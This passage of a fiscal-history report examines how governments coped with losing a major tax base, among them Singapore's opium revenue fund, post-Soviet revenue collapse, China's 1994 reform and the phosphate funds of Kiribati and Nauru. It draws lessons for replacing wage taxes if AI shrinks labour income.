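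Officials had looked for a substitute before the First World War and found nothing large enough. A poll tax on Chinese migrants would have had to be $10 or $15 a head (in Straits dollars, about 8.6 to the pound sterling). A representative of the Singapore merchants said an income tax was "fifty if not one hundred years in advance of the times".

At conferences in Geneva in 1924 and 1925, American and other delegates accused Britain of keeping opium legal for the money. Under this pressure, Britain promised to end opium smoking in its Far Eastern territories within 15 years of a date that a League of Nations commission would set once smuggling out of China was under control. London then pressed the colony to build up a fund. According to a 1926 letter in the files of the Colonial Office, the ministry that supervised the colonies, the fund was meant to answer the critics and to make sure that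 the colony could afford to keep Britain's promise.

Arthur Pountney, the colony's financial adviser, chaired the committee that designed the Opium Revenue Replacement Reserve Fund. Its report, which survives in the papers of the Colonial Office (1925), proposed to start with $30 million, of which $20 million was money the colony did not need to back its currency. The government would add a tenth of its revenue every year, invest everything in safe bonds and reinvest the interest. It would also raise the duties on liquor, tobacco and petroleum. The committee forecast revenue of no more than $27 million a year, so the yearly addition would be about $2.7 million. At 4 percent interest, the fund in millions of dollars after n years is then

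30 × 1.04ⁿ + 2.7 × (1.04ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.04

After 20 years this comes to about $146 million, which would earn $5.8 million a year. Pountney's own figure was $5.9 million, a little over half of what opium brought in at the time, so new taxes would have to cover the rest.

The scheme ran as planned for two years. Businessmen in the colony objected that they were paying for future generations while the colony still needed roads and hospitals, and they suspected that London would one day take the money. In 1927 the governor, Sir Hugh Clifford, promised the legislature that nobody would divert the capital without the consent of most of its unofficial members, those who were not civil servants (Colonial Office, 1927). The unofficial members still unanimously opposed a contribution for 1928, and the government suspended it. A committee then recommended abolishing the fund because it considered the end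 of opium smoking too remote to plan for.

Leopold Amery, the minister in London, refused, but his reply of December 1928 (Colonial Office 1928) also dropped the idea that the government could live on the fund's interest. He expected the fund to reach $42.7 million by January 1929, more than three years of net opium revenue, and thought that would be enough to cover a few difficult years while new taxes grew. He reasoned that smokers who gave up opium would spend the money on something else, which the government could tax instead. This reasoning is sound for any tax on a single product, but it is less reassuring about wages, because a worker who loses them doesn't have that money to spend elsewhere.

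Opium revenue fell sooner than anyone had planned because of an unexpected collapse in rubber and tin prices. Employers laid off workers, and labourers went home. Departures from Malaya exceeded arrivals by about 187,000 in 1931 and 163,000 in 1932, out of a population of 4.4 million. Gross opium revenue fell from $13.9 million in 1928 to $8.3 million in 1930, when it still supplied 23 percent of the colony's revenue net of costs, according to a treasurer's memorandum kept by the Colonial Office. In 1931 it was about $6.1 million.

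The colony asked to use the fund. In February 1933 the new minister, Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, let it spend the interest for three years but refused to release any capital. The Colonial Office (1933) despatch explains that the government had built the fund to cover losses from suppressing opium, whereas the current loss came from a slump and emigration. It adds that taking half the capital would look bad in Geneva.

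The interest still replaced about a third of the opium revenue the colony had lost by 1932. The *Annual Report on the Social and Economic Progress of the People* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1934) shows that the colony began paying the interest into ordinary revenue in January 1932. This added about $2.3 million that year, when opium revenue was $7.0 million below its 1928 level. The government had also raised the petrol duty from 5 to 35 cents a gallon in September 1931, and petroleum receipts rose by $1.4 million in 1932. Together, the interest and the petrol duty replaced a little over half of the loss. These estimates are rough because liquor receipts were falling at the same time.

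The fund did well as an investment. It was worth $57.5 million at the end of 1932, close to the $61 million that Pountney's formula gives for that date, even though the colony had contributed for only two of the seven years. Reinvested interest explains part of this result, and rising bond prices in 1932 probably explain much of the rest.

The fund was never used as Pountney intended. When Japan occupied Singapore in 1942, the League had not yet set the starting date for the 15-year phase-out. The British announced a total ban on opium smoking in 1943, while Japan still held the colony, and enforced it when they returned, so the revenue ended at once instead of gradually. The fund was by then safe in London securities, although a 1947 report estimated that about $9 million was missing because the British had spent the interest earned during the war. In 1952 it held $55 million, which bought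 much less than it would have before the war. The government refused a request to spend some of it on treating addicts, moved the money to a development reserve the next year, and had merged it into the general surplus by 1959. Kim writes that what happened to the fund after the war is still not completely clear.

Singapore eventually replaced its opium revenue with taxes. It introduced a lasting income tax in 1948, about 40 years after the merchants' spokesman had said such a tax was half a century too early.

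### How much the order of events explains

In these four cases, governments fared better when they had a replacement in place before abolishing the old tax. Britain and the United States had a working replacement and avoided a crisis, the Straits government had a partial one and got by, and France had none and ended in hyperinflation. But Britain and the United States also had good credit and officials who could collect the new tax, and the American tax raised several times what liquor taxes had. Any of these advantages might have been enough to avoid a crisis. The French Assembly had none of them, and its taxpayers had begun refusing to pay before it abolished any taxes.

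A government's ability to borrow probably matters more than the order in which it ends one tax and starts another. Borrowing can cover a gap of a few years between the two, and most rich countries could do this now if wage tax revenue fell. The delay would add to their debt, though, and it is hard to forecast how long lenders would keep lending.

The Straits fund bears more directly on the proposal by Dynan and colleagues that Congress write triggers into law in advance. The colony's trigger depended on why revenue fell. When opium revenue dropped by half, the colony could not spend the fund's capital because the cause was a slump rather than a League of Nations ruling. Economists may argue for years about whether AI, an ageing population or a recession has shrunk the wage base, and a trigger that required proof that AI was the cause could delay the money for just as long. A trigger tied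 to the revenue itself would have released the money in Singapore by 1930.

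## Revenue collapse after central planning: the former Soviet states, Poland and China

The 15 countries that emerged from the Soviet Union in 1991 lost revenue from almost every tax within a few years, because company profits, shop sales and wages all shrank faster than the economy as a whole. Cheasty (1996), in *The Revenue Decline in the Countries of the Former Soviet Union*, calculated that they collected 25 percent of GDP on average in 1995, compared with 41 percent in the Soviet Union in 1989. Britain in 1842 and the Straits Settlements in the 1920s, by contrast, had time to prepare for the loss of a single tax. The former Soviet states are the nearest precedent for a sudden loss that reaches wages as well as profits. Poland also left central planning but with much less damage, and China's revenue fell even further relative to GDP while its economy was booming.

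### Taxes that few people saw

Planned economies took most of their revenue from the enterprises they owned. *Tax Systems in Transition Economies* (Martinez-Vazquez and McNab, 1999) describes three main taxes, on profits, turnover and payrolls, which together brought in almost 80 percent of tax revenue in Czechoslovakia and Poland and about half in Hungary.

The profit tax rate was typically 50 or 60 percent, but officials and managers usually negotiated what each enterprise paid. The state also owned the enterprises and could take the rest of their profit, so it hardly mattered which part counted as tax.

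The turnover tax was the difference between two prices that planners set. If a coat sold for 100 roubles and the planners allowed the factory and the shop 60 between them, the state kept 40. If a loaf sold for 20 kopecks and cost 30 to make, the tax was minus 10 kopecks, in effect a subsidy.

Enterprises also paid payroll tax and withheld income tax, and they often quoted workers only their net pay. They had to settle their bills through the state bank, so officials could monitor payments and collect the state's share directly. Inspectors reportedly checked every enterprise every year, which was possible because there were so few enterprises. This system needed hardly any tax officials, and the Soviet Union had no separate tax inspectorate until July 1990. It also didn't need the public's cooperation, since ordinary people did not report their own income.

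The turnover tax failed early. Sinelnikov-Mourylev and Trofimov (1999), in *Fiscal Crisis and Macroeconomic Stabilization in Russia*, describe how the Soviet government relaxed its control of wholesale prices in the late 1980s but kept shop prices fixed. If the cost of supplying a coat rises from 60 to 90 roubles and the shop still charges 100, the tax falls from 40 roubles to 10, even if the shop sells as many coats as before. In 1991 the government lost control of prices and the tax collapsed. Sinelnikov-Mourylev and Trofimov estimate that Russia's deficit in 1992, including spending outside the official budget, was 29 percent of GDP. Russia had no market for government debt, so it printed money, as revolutionary France had done.

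### Which governments kept their revenue

| Government revenue, percent of GDP | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 41 | 33 | 40 | 41 |
| Latvia | 37 | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Lithuania | 41 | 34 | 28 | 24 |
| Ukraine | 38 | 44 | 44 | 41 |
| Belarus | 48 | 46 | 52 | 44 |
| Russia | 46 | 46 | 41 | 36 |
| Armenia | 26 | 27 | 24 | 14 |
| Georgia | 34 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of all 15 countries | 35 | 33 | 31 | 25 |

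Estonia's ratio of revenue to GDP fell by a fifth in one year, then took three years to recover, reaching 41 percent by 1994. Cheasty blames war and civil unrest for some of the most extreme losses, which surely include Georgia's. The Central Asian states also lost transfers from Moscow that had been worth 20 percent of GDP or more in the late 1980s.

Ukraine and Belarus, which look like successes, had kept part of the old system and went on taxing wages and other costs as though they were profit. As the slump spread, they had to grant more exemptions to enterprises asking for relief. Reforming quickly did not guarantee success either. All three Baltic states did so, yet Lithuania's revenue fell to 24 percent of GDP.

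Between 1989 and 1994, average revenue fell by 12.3 points of GDP. Taxes on enterprises accounted for 5.2 points of the fall, levies on foreign trade for 4.6 and consumption taxes for 2.9. The loss on trade is the most surprising, since much of it was in oil and gas, and the new governments had just freed energy prices. They lost this revenue because they had chosen very open trade and had few border controls and no customs service.

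### Higher rates on shrinking pay

Taxes on wages brought in 8.0 percent of GDP in the Soviet Union in 1989 and an average of 8.2 percent in its successor states in 1994. The share stayed about the same only because a pension reform in 1991 raised the payroll tax from 9 percent to an eventual 36 percent in most countries.

Payroll tax revenue rose from 3.5 to 5.6 percent of GDP. If taxed pay had kept its share of the economy, quadrupling the rate to 36 percent would have raised revenue to 14 percent of GDP. The taxed wage base therefore seems to have shrunk by more than half relative to GDP. This estimate is rough because some countries may not have reached the 36 percent rate by 1994 and the average gives Estonia the same weight as Russia. Some of the missing pay had moved off the books.

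Income tax fell from 4.4 to 2.6 percent of GDP over the same years. In 10 of the 13 countries with data, Cheasty finds that lower real wages, plus a minor contribution from unemployment, fully explain the fall in income and payroll taxes, so most of the loss came from people who still had jobs but earned less. She also thinks the payroll tax itself reduced revenue from other taxes. An employer who pays 36 percent on top of wages has less profit to tax and offers lower pay, so governments lost part of what they gained from the payroll tax through lower profit and income tax revenue.

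The Soviet successor states could quadruple their payroll tax because it started so low, but a rich country that already taxes labour at 35 percent has much less room for an increase. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the rate would have to rise to about 47 percent to bring in the same share of national income, even if nobody worked less or hid any pay. But people do respond to high taxes on labour. In 1998 Ukraine introduced a flat charge for small businesses that was far lower than the taxes on salaries, and many employees then re-registered as independent consultants while working for the same firm.

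### How a VAT can lose money

Half of the former Soviet countries collected less from their new VAT than from the turnover tax it replaced. Some loss was unavoidable, because the old tax had rates of several hundred percent on certain goods. Several governments then cut the VAT rate to help businesses cope with the jump in prices. Russia lowered its rate from 28 to 20 percent in January 1993.

The rest of the loss came from bad design. Where businesses kept no proper invoices, officials often charged VAT on an assumed fixed markup over cost. Prices were rising fast and unpredictably, so actual markups could be far above the official one. Suppose a shop bought goods for 100 and sold them for 180, and the VAT rate was 20 percent. An ordinary VAT would take a fifth of the 80 that the shop added, or 16. If officials assumed a markup of 25 percent, the tax was only 5.

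Some VAT was also due only when the customer paid. In the first four months of 1992, unpaid bills between Russian enterprises equaled 100 percent of GDP, and by the time the money arrived, inflation had destroyed much of its value. The rules for buyers and sellers also did not match. For example, if a seller owes the tax only when paid but the buyer can deduct it on delivery, the government credits the buyer for tax it has not yet received.

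VAT on trade between the new states was a further problem. Most countries charge VAT on imports and exempt exports. The former Soviet states taxed exports and exempted imports when trading with each other, because they had no proper borders at which to tax imports, but eventually followed the usual rule for trade with other countries. A Russian exporter therefore owed VAT on a sale to Kazakhstan but not on one to Germany, and had an incentive to report that goods sold to Kazakhstan had gone to Germany. Compliance on traded goods was low.

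Rich countries have the invoices and customs posts that these governments lacked, so they are unlikely to repeat most of these mistakes. The United States could still repeat the one about borders if individual states, rather than the federal government, introduced VATs, because goods cross state lines without passing through customs.

### Poland, Russia and the habit of paying

Poland and Russia both introduced a personal income tax on 1 January 1992. Poland's government negotiated its tax with the trade unions. Wages rose to offset the new tax, and in 1994 the government dropped an unpopular tax on pay rises in state firms. Income tax became Poland's second-largest source of revenue, after VAT. Russia's government bargained instead with the owners of a few big oil, gas and metals exporters, whose income was easy to find. Its tax offices never learned to collect much from other companies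 or from individuals.

| Unpaid tax at year-end, percent of the year's tax receipts | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 6.0 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| Russia | 16.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Ukraine | 6.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Russian arrears jumped in January 1996, at the start of a presidential election campaign. Sinelnikov-Mourylev and Trofimov explain that President Yeltsin could not risk being tough on voters, while the Communists, who led the polls, openly supported firms that did not pay. Managers expected an amnesty whoever won. Yeltsin was re-elected and payments improved for a while, but the crisis returned in the autumn.

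Sinelnikov-Mourylev and Trofimov's explanation for this relapse applies well beyond Russia. When few firms evade tax, those that do earn extra profit but risk a fine. Once evasion is common, the risk of a penalty almost disappears and prices adjust to the evaders' lower costs. Honest firms can then no longer count on making a profit, so they have to start evading tax too or close.

Many Russian firms also paid the government in goods or by cancelling debts that it owed them. By 1997 about 40 percent of federal tax receipts came in these forms. Total government revenue was 39 percent of GDP that year, but the federal government's cash revenue had fallen from about 14 percent of GDP in 1993 to just over 9 percent. Since 1995 it had covered its deficits by selling bonds instead of borrowing from the central bank, and it needed cash to repay bondholders. It defaulted in August 1998.

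Some researchers trace the difference between Poland and its neighbours to trust. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, 83 percent of Poles said they would follow tax laws they considered unfair, compared with 53 percent of Russians and 36 percent of Ukrainians. These surveys are weak evidence that trust caused the difference, because they came more than a decade after the collapse and Poles may have learned to comply from a system that worked. By 2014 Poland also had larger tax arrears than either neighbour, although Polish and Russian attitudes had barely changed by 2010. Arrears exclude tax on income that tax offices never knew about, which is probably where Russia and Ukraine lost the most revenue. The hidden economy was about 38 percent of GDP in Russia in the early 1990s and about 20 percent in Poland.

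### Russia's flat tax

In 2001 Russia replaced income-tax rates of 12, 20 and 30 percent with a single rate of 13 percent. Income-tax revenue rose by 26 percent after adjusting for inflation, and several other countries copied the reform. *The Russian Flat Tax Reform* (Ivanova, Keen and Klemm, 2005) tested whether the lower rates had caused the increase.

The study used a survey that followed the same households in 2000 and 2001. Since people under-report their income, it estimated each household's true income from its spending. It compared 192 households that should have been paying the higher rates with 946 that the reform hardly affected. Tax payments grew by 37 percent in the typical household that was hardly affected, twice as fast as in the typical household whose rate had fallen. So the revenue boom came mainly from people whose tax rate had barely changed.

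Russia's income tax revenue rose from 2.4 to 2.9 percent of GDP in 2001 because wages rose. Real pay before tax grew by 11.6 percent that year, more than twice as fast as GDP, as workers recovered what they had lost in the 1998 crisis. Payroll tax rates also came down, and payroll tax revenue fell from 7.7 to 7.3 percent of GDP. The reform that other countries admired therefore left combined revenue from the two taxes almost unchanged, at 10.2 percent of GDP compared with 10.1 percent before.

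Compliance did improve. Households facing lower rates declared about 52 percent of their income before the reform and 68 percent afterwards, while the share for other households stayed at around 73 percent. Ivanova and colleagues cannot say whether lower rates or better enforcement caused the improvement. The government had given tax offices more powers, and from 2001 regional governments kept all the income tax they collected instead of 80 percent. *Myth and Reality of Flat Tax Reform* (Gorodnichenko, Martinez-Vazquez and Sabirianova Peter, 2008) concludes that changes in enforcement policy cannot account for the fall in evasion. If that is right, lower rates can lead people to declare hidden pay, but in Russia the extra declared income only limited the revenue lost from the rate cut. Lower rates are also little help where employers already report nearly all pay.

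### China: a growing economy with a shrinking budget

Wang's *China's 1994 Fiscal Reform* (1997) reports that China's revenue fell from 31 percent of GDP in 1978 to 11 percent in 1996. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (1996) compares this decline with those in other transition countries, but China's economy was growing by nearly 10 percent a year. Over the period, output grew about sixfold and total government revenue doubled after inflation, while the central government's revenue stayed about the same.

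Much of the fall in revenue resulted from policy. Ahmad (2011) explains in *Should China revisit the 1994 fiscal reforms?* that the state took all the profits of its enterprises before the reforms and taxed them at 33 percent afterwards. The state had also supplied those enterprises with their capital, so part of the lost revenue was money it no longer had to return to them. New private and collective firms then took business from state enterprises, many of which began to fail.

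The provinces made the loss worse. They collected nearly all taxes and owed Beijing an amount or a share negotiated in advance. A province that collected more risked having to hand over more, so many granted local firms tax breaks and moved money into funds outside the budget. Beijing renegotiated these contracts several times during the 1980s without stopping the decline.

China's cabinet, the State Council (1993), ordered a new tax system from 1 January 1994. The central and provincial governments would each have their own taxes and share VAT, with 75 percent going to the central government and 25 percent to the province. A new national tax service would collect the central and shared taxes, and provinces could no longer grant tax exemptions on their own.

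Unlike the Soviet Union, China already had people to do this work. It employed 581,000 tax officials in 1993, more than three times as many as in 1979, according to Wei Cui's *The Forgotten Reform*. Many had worked as what Chinese officials called nannies, calculating a firm's tax and making sure it paid. The 1994 reformers wanted taxpayers to file their own returns instead. Cui argues that the government had gradually abandoned this goal by the early 2000s, yet revenue rose. China's experience suggests that a government can replace a lost tax base without first building voluntary compliance.

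### What Beijing paid the provinces

The provinces could have blocked the reform, so the central government guaranteed that none would receive less than it had in 1993. The annual compensation was

compensation in year t = baseline × (1 + 0.3 × growth of VAT and consumption tax)ᵗ

where the baseline is what the province lost by joining. If those taxes grew by 20 percent a year, a province with a baseline of 10 billion yuan would receive 13.4 billion after five years. Over the same five years, 10 billion yuan of the taxes that the province gave up would grow to about 25 billion, so Beijing would keep about three-quarters of the increase.

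Chinese local officials learned in the autumn that 1993 would be the base year for their tax refunds, and they rushed to raise that year's revenue. Local revenue in December 1993 was more than double that of December 1992. Some governments urged banks to lend firms money to pay old tax debts, and some collected 1994 taxes in advance. As a result, Beijing collected 56 percent of all revenue in 1994 but had only 26 percent to spend after refunds and subsidies. Any government that compensates regions or industries for a new tax faces the same risk if it announces the base year before that year ends.

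Wang's figures show revenue falling from 11.6 percent of GDP in 1994 to 10.7 percent in 1995 before rising slightly in 1996, which contradicts Ahmad's claim that the turnaround was immediate. Wang estimated that evasion, unauthorised exemptions, unpaid tax and funds outside the budget lost the government as much revenue as it collected. But he was writing only three years after the reform, and later data support Ahmad's broader view that it worked. Revenue reached 22.7 percent of GDP in 2013, according to *China's Fiscal Revenue Is Shrinking as a Proportion of GDP* (Chen, 2019). By then China had regained a little over half of the revenue, as a share of GDP, that it lost between 1978 and 1993. It has never returned to the 1978 level.

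The VAT at the centre of the reform gave firms no credit for the tax they paid on machinery, contrary to the textbook rule. This discouraged investment but raised money efficiently, and the government later switched to the standard form. China had a large staff to run the VAT, and the central government kept most of the proceeds. These advantages seem to have mattered more than good design.

Local governments paid for much of the recovery. They kept most of their duties but had few taxes of their own, so they relied on land sales and indirect borrowing. Their debts had reached about 36 percent of GDP by 2010, and land revenue shrank when the property bubble burst in 2021. *China's tax conundrum* (Shi, 2025) reports that tax revenue has also fallen again, from 18 percent of GDP a decade ago to 14 percent in the first half of 2025 (21 percent with social contributions). The cut in the top VAT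 rate from 17 to 13 percent and the property slump explain this fall better than falling prices, which the economists Shi interviewed blame, among other things. Falling prices reduce GDP as well as tax receipts, so they explain little of a fall in the ratio.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A revenue collapse on Georgia's scale is very unlikely in rich countries, because their tax offices work and AI would probably raise output, whereas Russia's GDP fell by nearly half between 1990 and 1998. Estonia is more relevant, because it was a new state with a new tax system and still restored its ratio of revenue to GDP within three years, even during a slump.

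But some of the revenue loss after 1991 had little to do with weak officials. Lower wages also reduced consumption tax revenue, because people had less to spend. A government that replaced wage taxes with a VAT would still depend partly on workers' spending, unless the owners of AI lived and spent their money in the same country.

Economic activity also moved to businesses that paid little tax. Ukraine's private sector grew from 6 to 20 percent of GDP between 1993 and 1995, and Cheasty notes that new firms usually take time to recover their start-up costs. AI companies that spend heavily on data centres could likewise report little taxable profit for years, even in countries with excellent tax offices.

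China is the better guide to what happens when revenue lags behind a growing economy. Its leaders let revenue fall from 31 percent of GDP in 1978 to about 12 percent in 1993 before they overhauled the system. The decline was easier to tolerate because the government as a whole collected more money than before, and by ITIF's test China's tax base did not erode at all during those years.

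## Running out of minerals: paired cases of saving and failing to save

A government that depends on a mine gets clearer warning that it will lose revenue than China's leaders did. Kiribati and Nauru, two island countries in the central Pacific, both depended on phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser, and knew for decades that it would run out. Kiribati now has a fund worth more than three times its GDP, while Nauru lost most of its fund within 15 years and could not pay its civil servants.

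### Kiribati's reserve fund

Kiribati's phosphate, all from the island of Banaba, made up 80 percent of exports and 50 percent of government revenue until 1979 (Commonwealth Governance, *Economy of Kiribati*). Britain, which ran the colony, set up the Revenue Equalization Reserve Fund in 1956 with the equivalent of A$556,000 from war assets and general revenue. In 1962 a British minister told Parliament that the fund was growing "against the time when revenue from phosphates ceases" (Hansard, 1962). But yearly figures that another minister later gave Parliament show that the colony paid in nothing from 1962 to 1967 (Hansard, *Gilbert Islands*).

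The world price of phosphate rose almost fivefold between 1973 and 1975. The colony put A$26.4 million into the fund in 1974 and 1975, nearly three-quarters of all its deposits from 1968 to 1976, and used only A$8.4 million of phosphate money to balance its budget in those two years. When mining ended in 1979, the year of independence, the fund held A$69 million.

The end of phosphate mining nearly halved Kiribati's GDP in 1980, according to the World Bank's *Pacific Island Economies* (1993). Britain agreed to cover the budget deficits that remained until 1982 after an expected A$4.25 million a year in interest from the fund (Hansard 1979). That interest would replace just over half of the A$7.7 million budget gap that phosphate had closed in 1977. Foreign aid then became the main replacement. Between 1987 and 1992, grants averaged 40 percent of GDP, taxes 20 percent and withdrawals from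 the fund 12 percent. The fund helped to support the budget, but it did not revive the economy. *The Kiribati economy* (Throsby 2001) found that real GDP per head was little different from its level 20 years earlier.

The fund later came close to failing. Kiribati had no legal limit on withdrawals, only a 1996 agreement in parliament to keep the fund's value per person at A$4,700 after inflation. In the 1990s the government used a temporary rise in fishing income to hire more civil servants. When that income fell, it withdrew an average of A$30 million a year from 2004 to 2008, or 20 percent of GDP, according to Gould's *Managing manna from below*. The Asian Development Bank's *Revenue Equalization Reserve Fund* reports that failed investments in Icelandic banks cost more than A$30 million. By 2012 the fund's value per person, in 1996 dollars, had fallen from over A$7,100 to about A$3,700.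 The IMF had projected that the money would run out by 2030.

Revenue from tuna fishing licences prevented that. Eight Pacific countries, including Kiribati and Nauru, began selling fishing rights under a common licensing scheme, and Kiribati's licence revenue rose from 17 percent of GDP in 2011 to 88 percent in 2015, according to *Kiribati's unique economic structure* (Devpolicy Blog). The government paid A$130 million into the fund between 2014 and 2016. It also replaced its fund managers and split the money evenly between government bonds and shares. The rest of the fund's growth came from a long rise in share prices. The fund reached A$1.67 billion in June 2025, according to *Kiribati's RERF Hits Historic $1.67 Billion Milestone* (Ministry of Finance and Economic Development, 2025).

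### Nauru's royalties trust

Nauru, which the IMF now lists as the Republic of Naoero, became independent in 1968 and took over its phosphate mine. The phosphate earned about $100 million a year, which a trust fund, the landowners and the government shared, according to Crump (1996). Nauruans paid no income tax. The government knew the phosphate would run out and meant to copy Kuwait by investing the proceeds.

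The trust held separate funds for long-term investment, landowners, housing and the repair of mined land. On paper it was independent of the government's budget, but Gould found little separation between the two in practice. Most of the money went into foreign property, including an office tower in Melbourne. Phosphate exports fell from 1.5 million tonnes in 1988 to 0.5 million in 1991, but the government kept spending and borrowed against the trust at high interest rates. The property lost money in the 1990s, and some people got rich from the mismanagement. The trust's value fell from A$1.3 billion in 1990 to A$300 million in 2004.

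At the end of 2003, Nauru's government could not pay public wages for Christmas until Australia stepped in. Hughes estimates in *From Riches to Rags* that the country's communal assets were by then worth at most A$30 million. She calculates that if Nauru had invested half of its phosphate earnings at 7 percent a year, it would have had more than A$8 billion. Her earnings figures are adjusted for inflation, so 7 percent is optimistic. At 4 percent above inflation, the same savings would have reached about A$4.3 billion by 2001. Withdrawing 4 percent of that would have provided more than A$15,000 each year for each of Nauru's 11,000 people.

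Nauru's revenue recovered because other countries began paying it for something other than minerals. Australia reopened a centre for asylum seekers on the island in 2012, and the centre supplied 58 percent of government revenue in 2019/20 (Howes and Surandiran, *Nauru*, 2021). Fishing licences brought in much of the rest. In 2016 the government started a new trust fund, with Australia and Taiwan as donors and joint managers. The fund will not pay anything out until the 2030s, and it was worth about 155 percent of GDP in fiscal 2025 (IMF, 2025).

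### Why one fund lasted

Hughes blames Nauru's failure on communal ownership. If the money had gone to families, she argues, some would have wasted it, but nobody could have mismanaged it on that scale. Kiribati is a counterexample, because its fund was also communal and its government had sole control of it. Kiribati's fund was no more open than Nauru's either, and as late as 2014 it got the minimum score, 1 out of 10, on a disclosure index.

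Unlike Nauru, Kiribati held bonds and shares rather than buildings, reinvested most of its fund's income for 20 years, and avoided borrowing against the fund. Debt probably did the most damage in Nauru, because it let the government spend the trust's capital without anyone having to approve a withdrawal. Kiribati's fund was also much smaller per person at first, so there was less to steal, and aid donors covered deficits that might otherwise have emptied it. Legal separation doesn't explain the difference in outcomes, since Nauru's trust was formally separate from the budget and Kiribati's fund was part of it. Two countries are too few to tell how much each of the other factors mattered.

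### Rules for taking money out

Papua New Guinea tried to limit withdrawals from its mining revenue fund with a forecast. From 1974 the government could withdraw the largest amount it expected mining revenue to sustain for five years. The forecasts moved with metal prices, so the permitted amount rose from 31 million kina in 1978 to more than 80 million in 1981 and fell to around 20 million in 1983. The fund was supposed to steady the budget but passed these swings on to it. In 1986 the government gave itself the right to withdraw as much as it liked, and in 1999 it used the last of the money to repay debt.

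Timor-Leste, which depends on offshore oil and gas, pays all of its petroleum revenue into a fund. Each year the government may withdraw 3 percent of its petroleum wealth, which is the fund's balance plus the present value of future petroleum revenue. The limit for 2009 was $408 million, which implies wealth of $13.6 billion, more than half of it still underground. The government can exceed the limit if it explains to parliament why that is in the country's long-term interest, and in 2009 it withdrew $512 million.

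Kiribati adopted its first binding policy in 2020. According to the *RERF Annual Report 2024* (2025) of Kiribati's Ministry of Finance and Economic Development, the government could withdraw only earnings above what the fund needed to keep its value at A$1 billion after inflation. The Cabinet loosened this rule in November 2023. The government may now withdraw whatever the fund earned above 2 percent in the previous year, and must spend it on development projects. If the fund earns 6 percent while prices rise by 4 percent, the government can take 4 percent, and the fund loses about 2 percent of its purchasing power.

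The test also blocks withdrawals after a bad year in the markets, such as 2022, when the fund lost 12 percent. The IMF's *Kiribati 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) recommends instead capping withdrawals at 3 to 5 percent of the balance, which would preserve the fund over time and still allow withdrawals when returns are poor.

### Alaska's withdrawals and the citizens' dividend

Alaska already uses a rule of that kind. Voters created its Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which reserves at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for it. In 1980, with oil money pouring in, the legislature abolished the state income tax. Oil production peaked in 1988, and after the price crashed in 2014 the state spent most of its other savings. Since 2018 the withdrawal each year has been

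withdrawal = 5 percent × average value of the fund at the end of the first five of the previous six fiscal years

Each year, Alaska can withdraw up to 5 percent of its Permanent Fund's average value over recent years (5.25 percent in the first three years). Averaging smooths out market swings and lowers the withdrawal as a share of the fund's current value when the fund is growing. If the fund grows by 4 percent a year, that share is about 4.5 percent. This money has usually supplied more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue, so Alaska has largely replaced its oil revenue with investment income and still has no personal income tax or state sales tax.

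The withdrawal also has to pay for a dividend. Since 1982 the state has sent an equal sum each year to nearly every resident. A law from that year sets the total payout at 10.5 percent of the fund's combined realised income over five years. If that income averages $4 billion a year, the dividend costs $2.1 billion, or about $3,400 each for 620,000 people. A withdrawal of $3.7 billion would then leave $1.6 billion for schools, roads and everything else.

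In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which came to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete with other spending in the annual budget. The 2018 law capped the total withdrawal but did not say how to divide it, so legislators have fought over the split every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full dividend. He tried to pay for it by cutting public services, above all the state university, which led to a campaign to remove him from office. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same nominal amount as the first one in 1982.

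Cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on everybody. A cut of $2,000 takes 10 percent from someone with an income of $20,000 and 1 percent from someone with $200,000. An income tax would spare the first person. The state House passed one in 2017, but the Senate rejected it. Alaskans watch the fund because they get a cheque from it, and this has probably helped to protect it from Nauru's fate. But the cheque also makes it hard to use the fund for public services, and a government that wanted to pay for both would need a much larger fund.

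### How large a fund has to be

The size of a fund that replaces a tax follows from the withdrawal rate:

fund ÷ GDP = revenue to replace (as a share of GDP) ÷ withdrawal rate

At 4 percent, replacing each point of GDP in lost revenue requires a fund worth 25 percent of GDP. The table applies this to the hypothetical country whose labour share fell by ten points, and to the loss of all taxes on employees' pay in the average OECD country. The last column assumes that the fund's annual return exceeds the economy's growth rate by 3 percentage points.

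| Revenue to replace, percent of GDP | Fund needed at 4 percent, percent of GDP | Years to build it by saving 1 percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (net loss after higher capital taxes) | 37.5 | 25 |
| 3.5 (labour taxes alone) | 87.5 | 44 |
| 14 (all taxes on employees' pay) | 350 | 83 |

The ministry puts Kiribati's fund at 368 percent of GDP at the end of 2024, so it is about large enough to do what the last row describes. The ministry's *Fiscal Strategy for the 2026 Budget* (2026) proposes to withdraw A$78 million, or 15 percent of GDP. That is only 19 percent of the budget, because the government spends so much relative to the economy. In 30 years, Norway has built a fund worth about four times its GDP by saving the state's net oil income and spending only around 3 percent of the fund a year.

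A large economy would struggle to do the same. For the United States, the last row comes to more than $100 trillion, which exceeds the value of all shares on American stock exchanges. The first row comes to about $11 trillion, which is conceivable over several decades, but Congress would have to raise taxes or borrow to buy the shares because it has no oil windfall to invest.

The 4 percent rate is also slightly too high for the revenue to keep pace with GDP. If the fund earns 5 percent after inflation and the economy grows by 2 percent, withdrawing 4 percent leaves the fund growing by only 1 percent. To keep pace, it could withdraw only 3 percent, so the fund in the last row would have to be 467 percent of GDP.

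### New taxes in Saudi Arabia and Oman

Saudi Arabia also had large reserves, but it introduced new taxes too. Oil supplied around 90 percent of government revenue in the early 2010s. After the price fell in 2014, the government drew heavily on its foreign reserves, and in 2016 it agreed with the other Gulf monarchies to introduce VAT. The tax started at 5 percent in January 2018. In May 2020, after the pandemic cut oil demand, the government announced an increase to 15 percent, which took effect on 1 July. Revenue from taxes on goods and services, which include excises as well as VAT, roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021. Oil still supplies more than half of government revenue.

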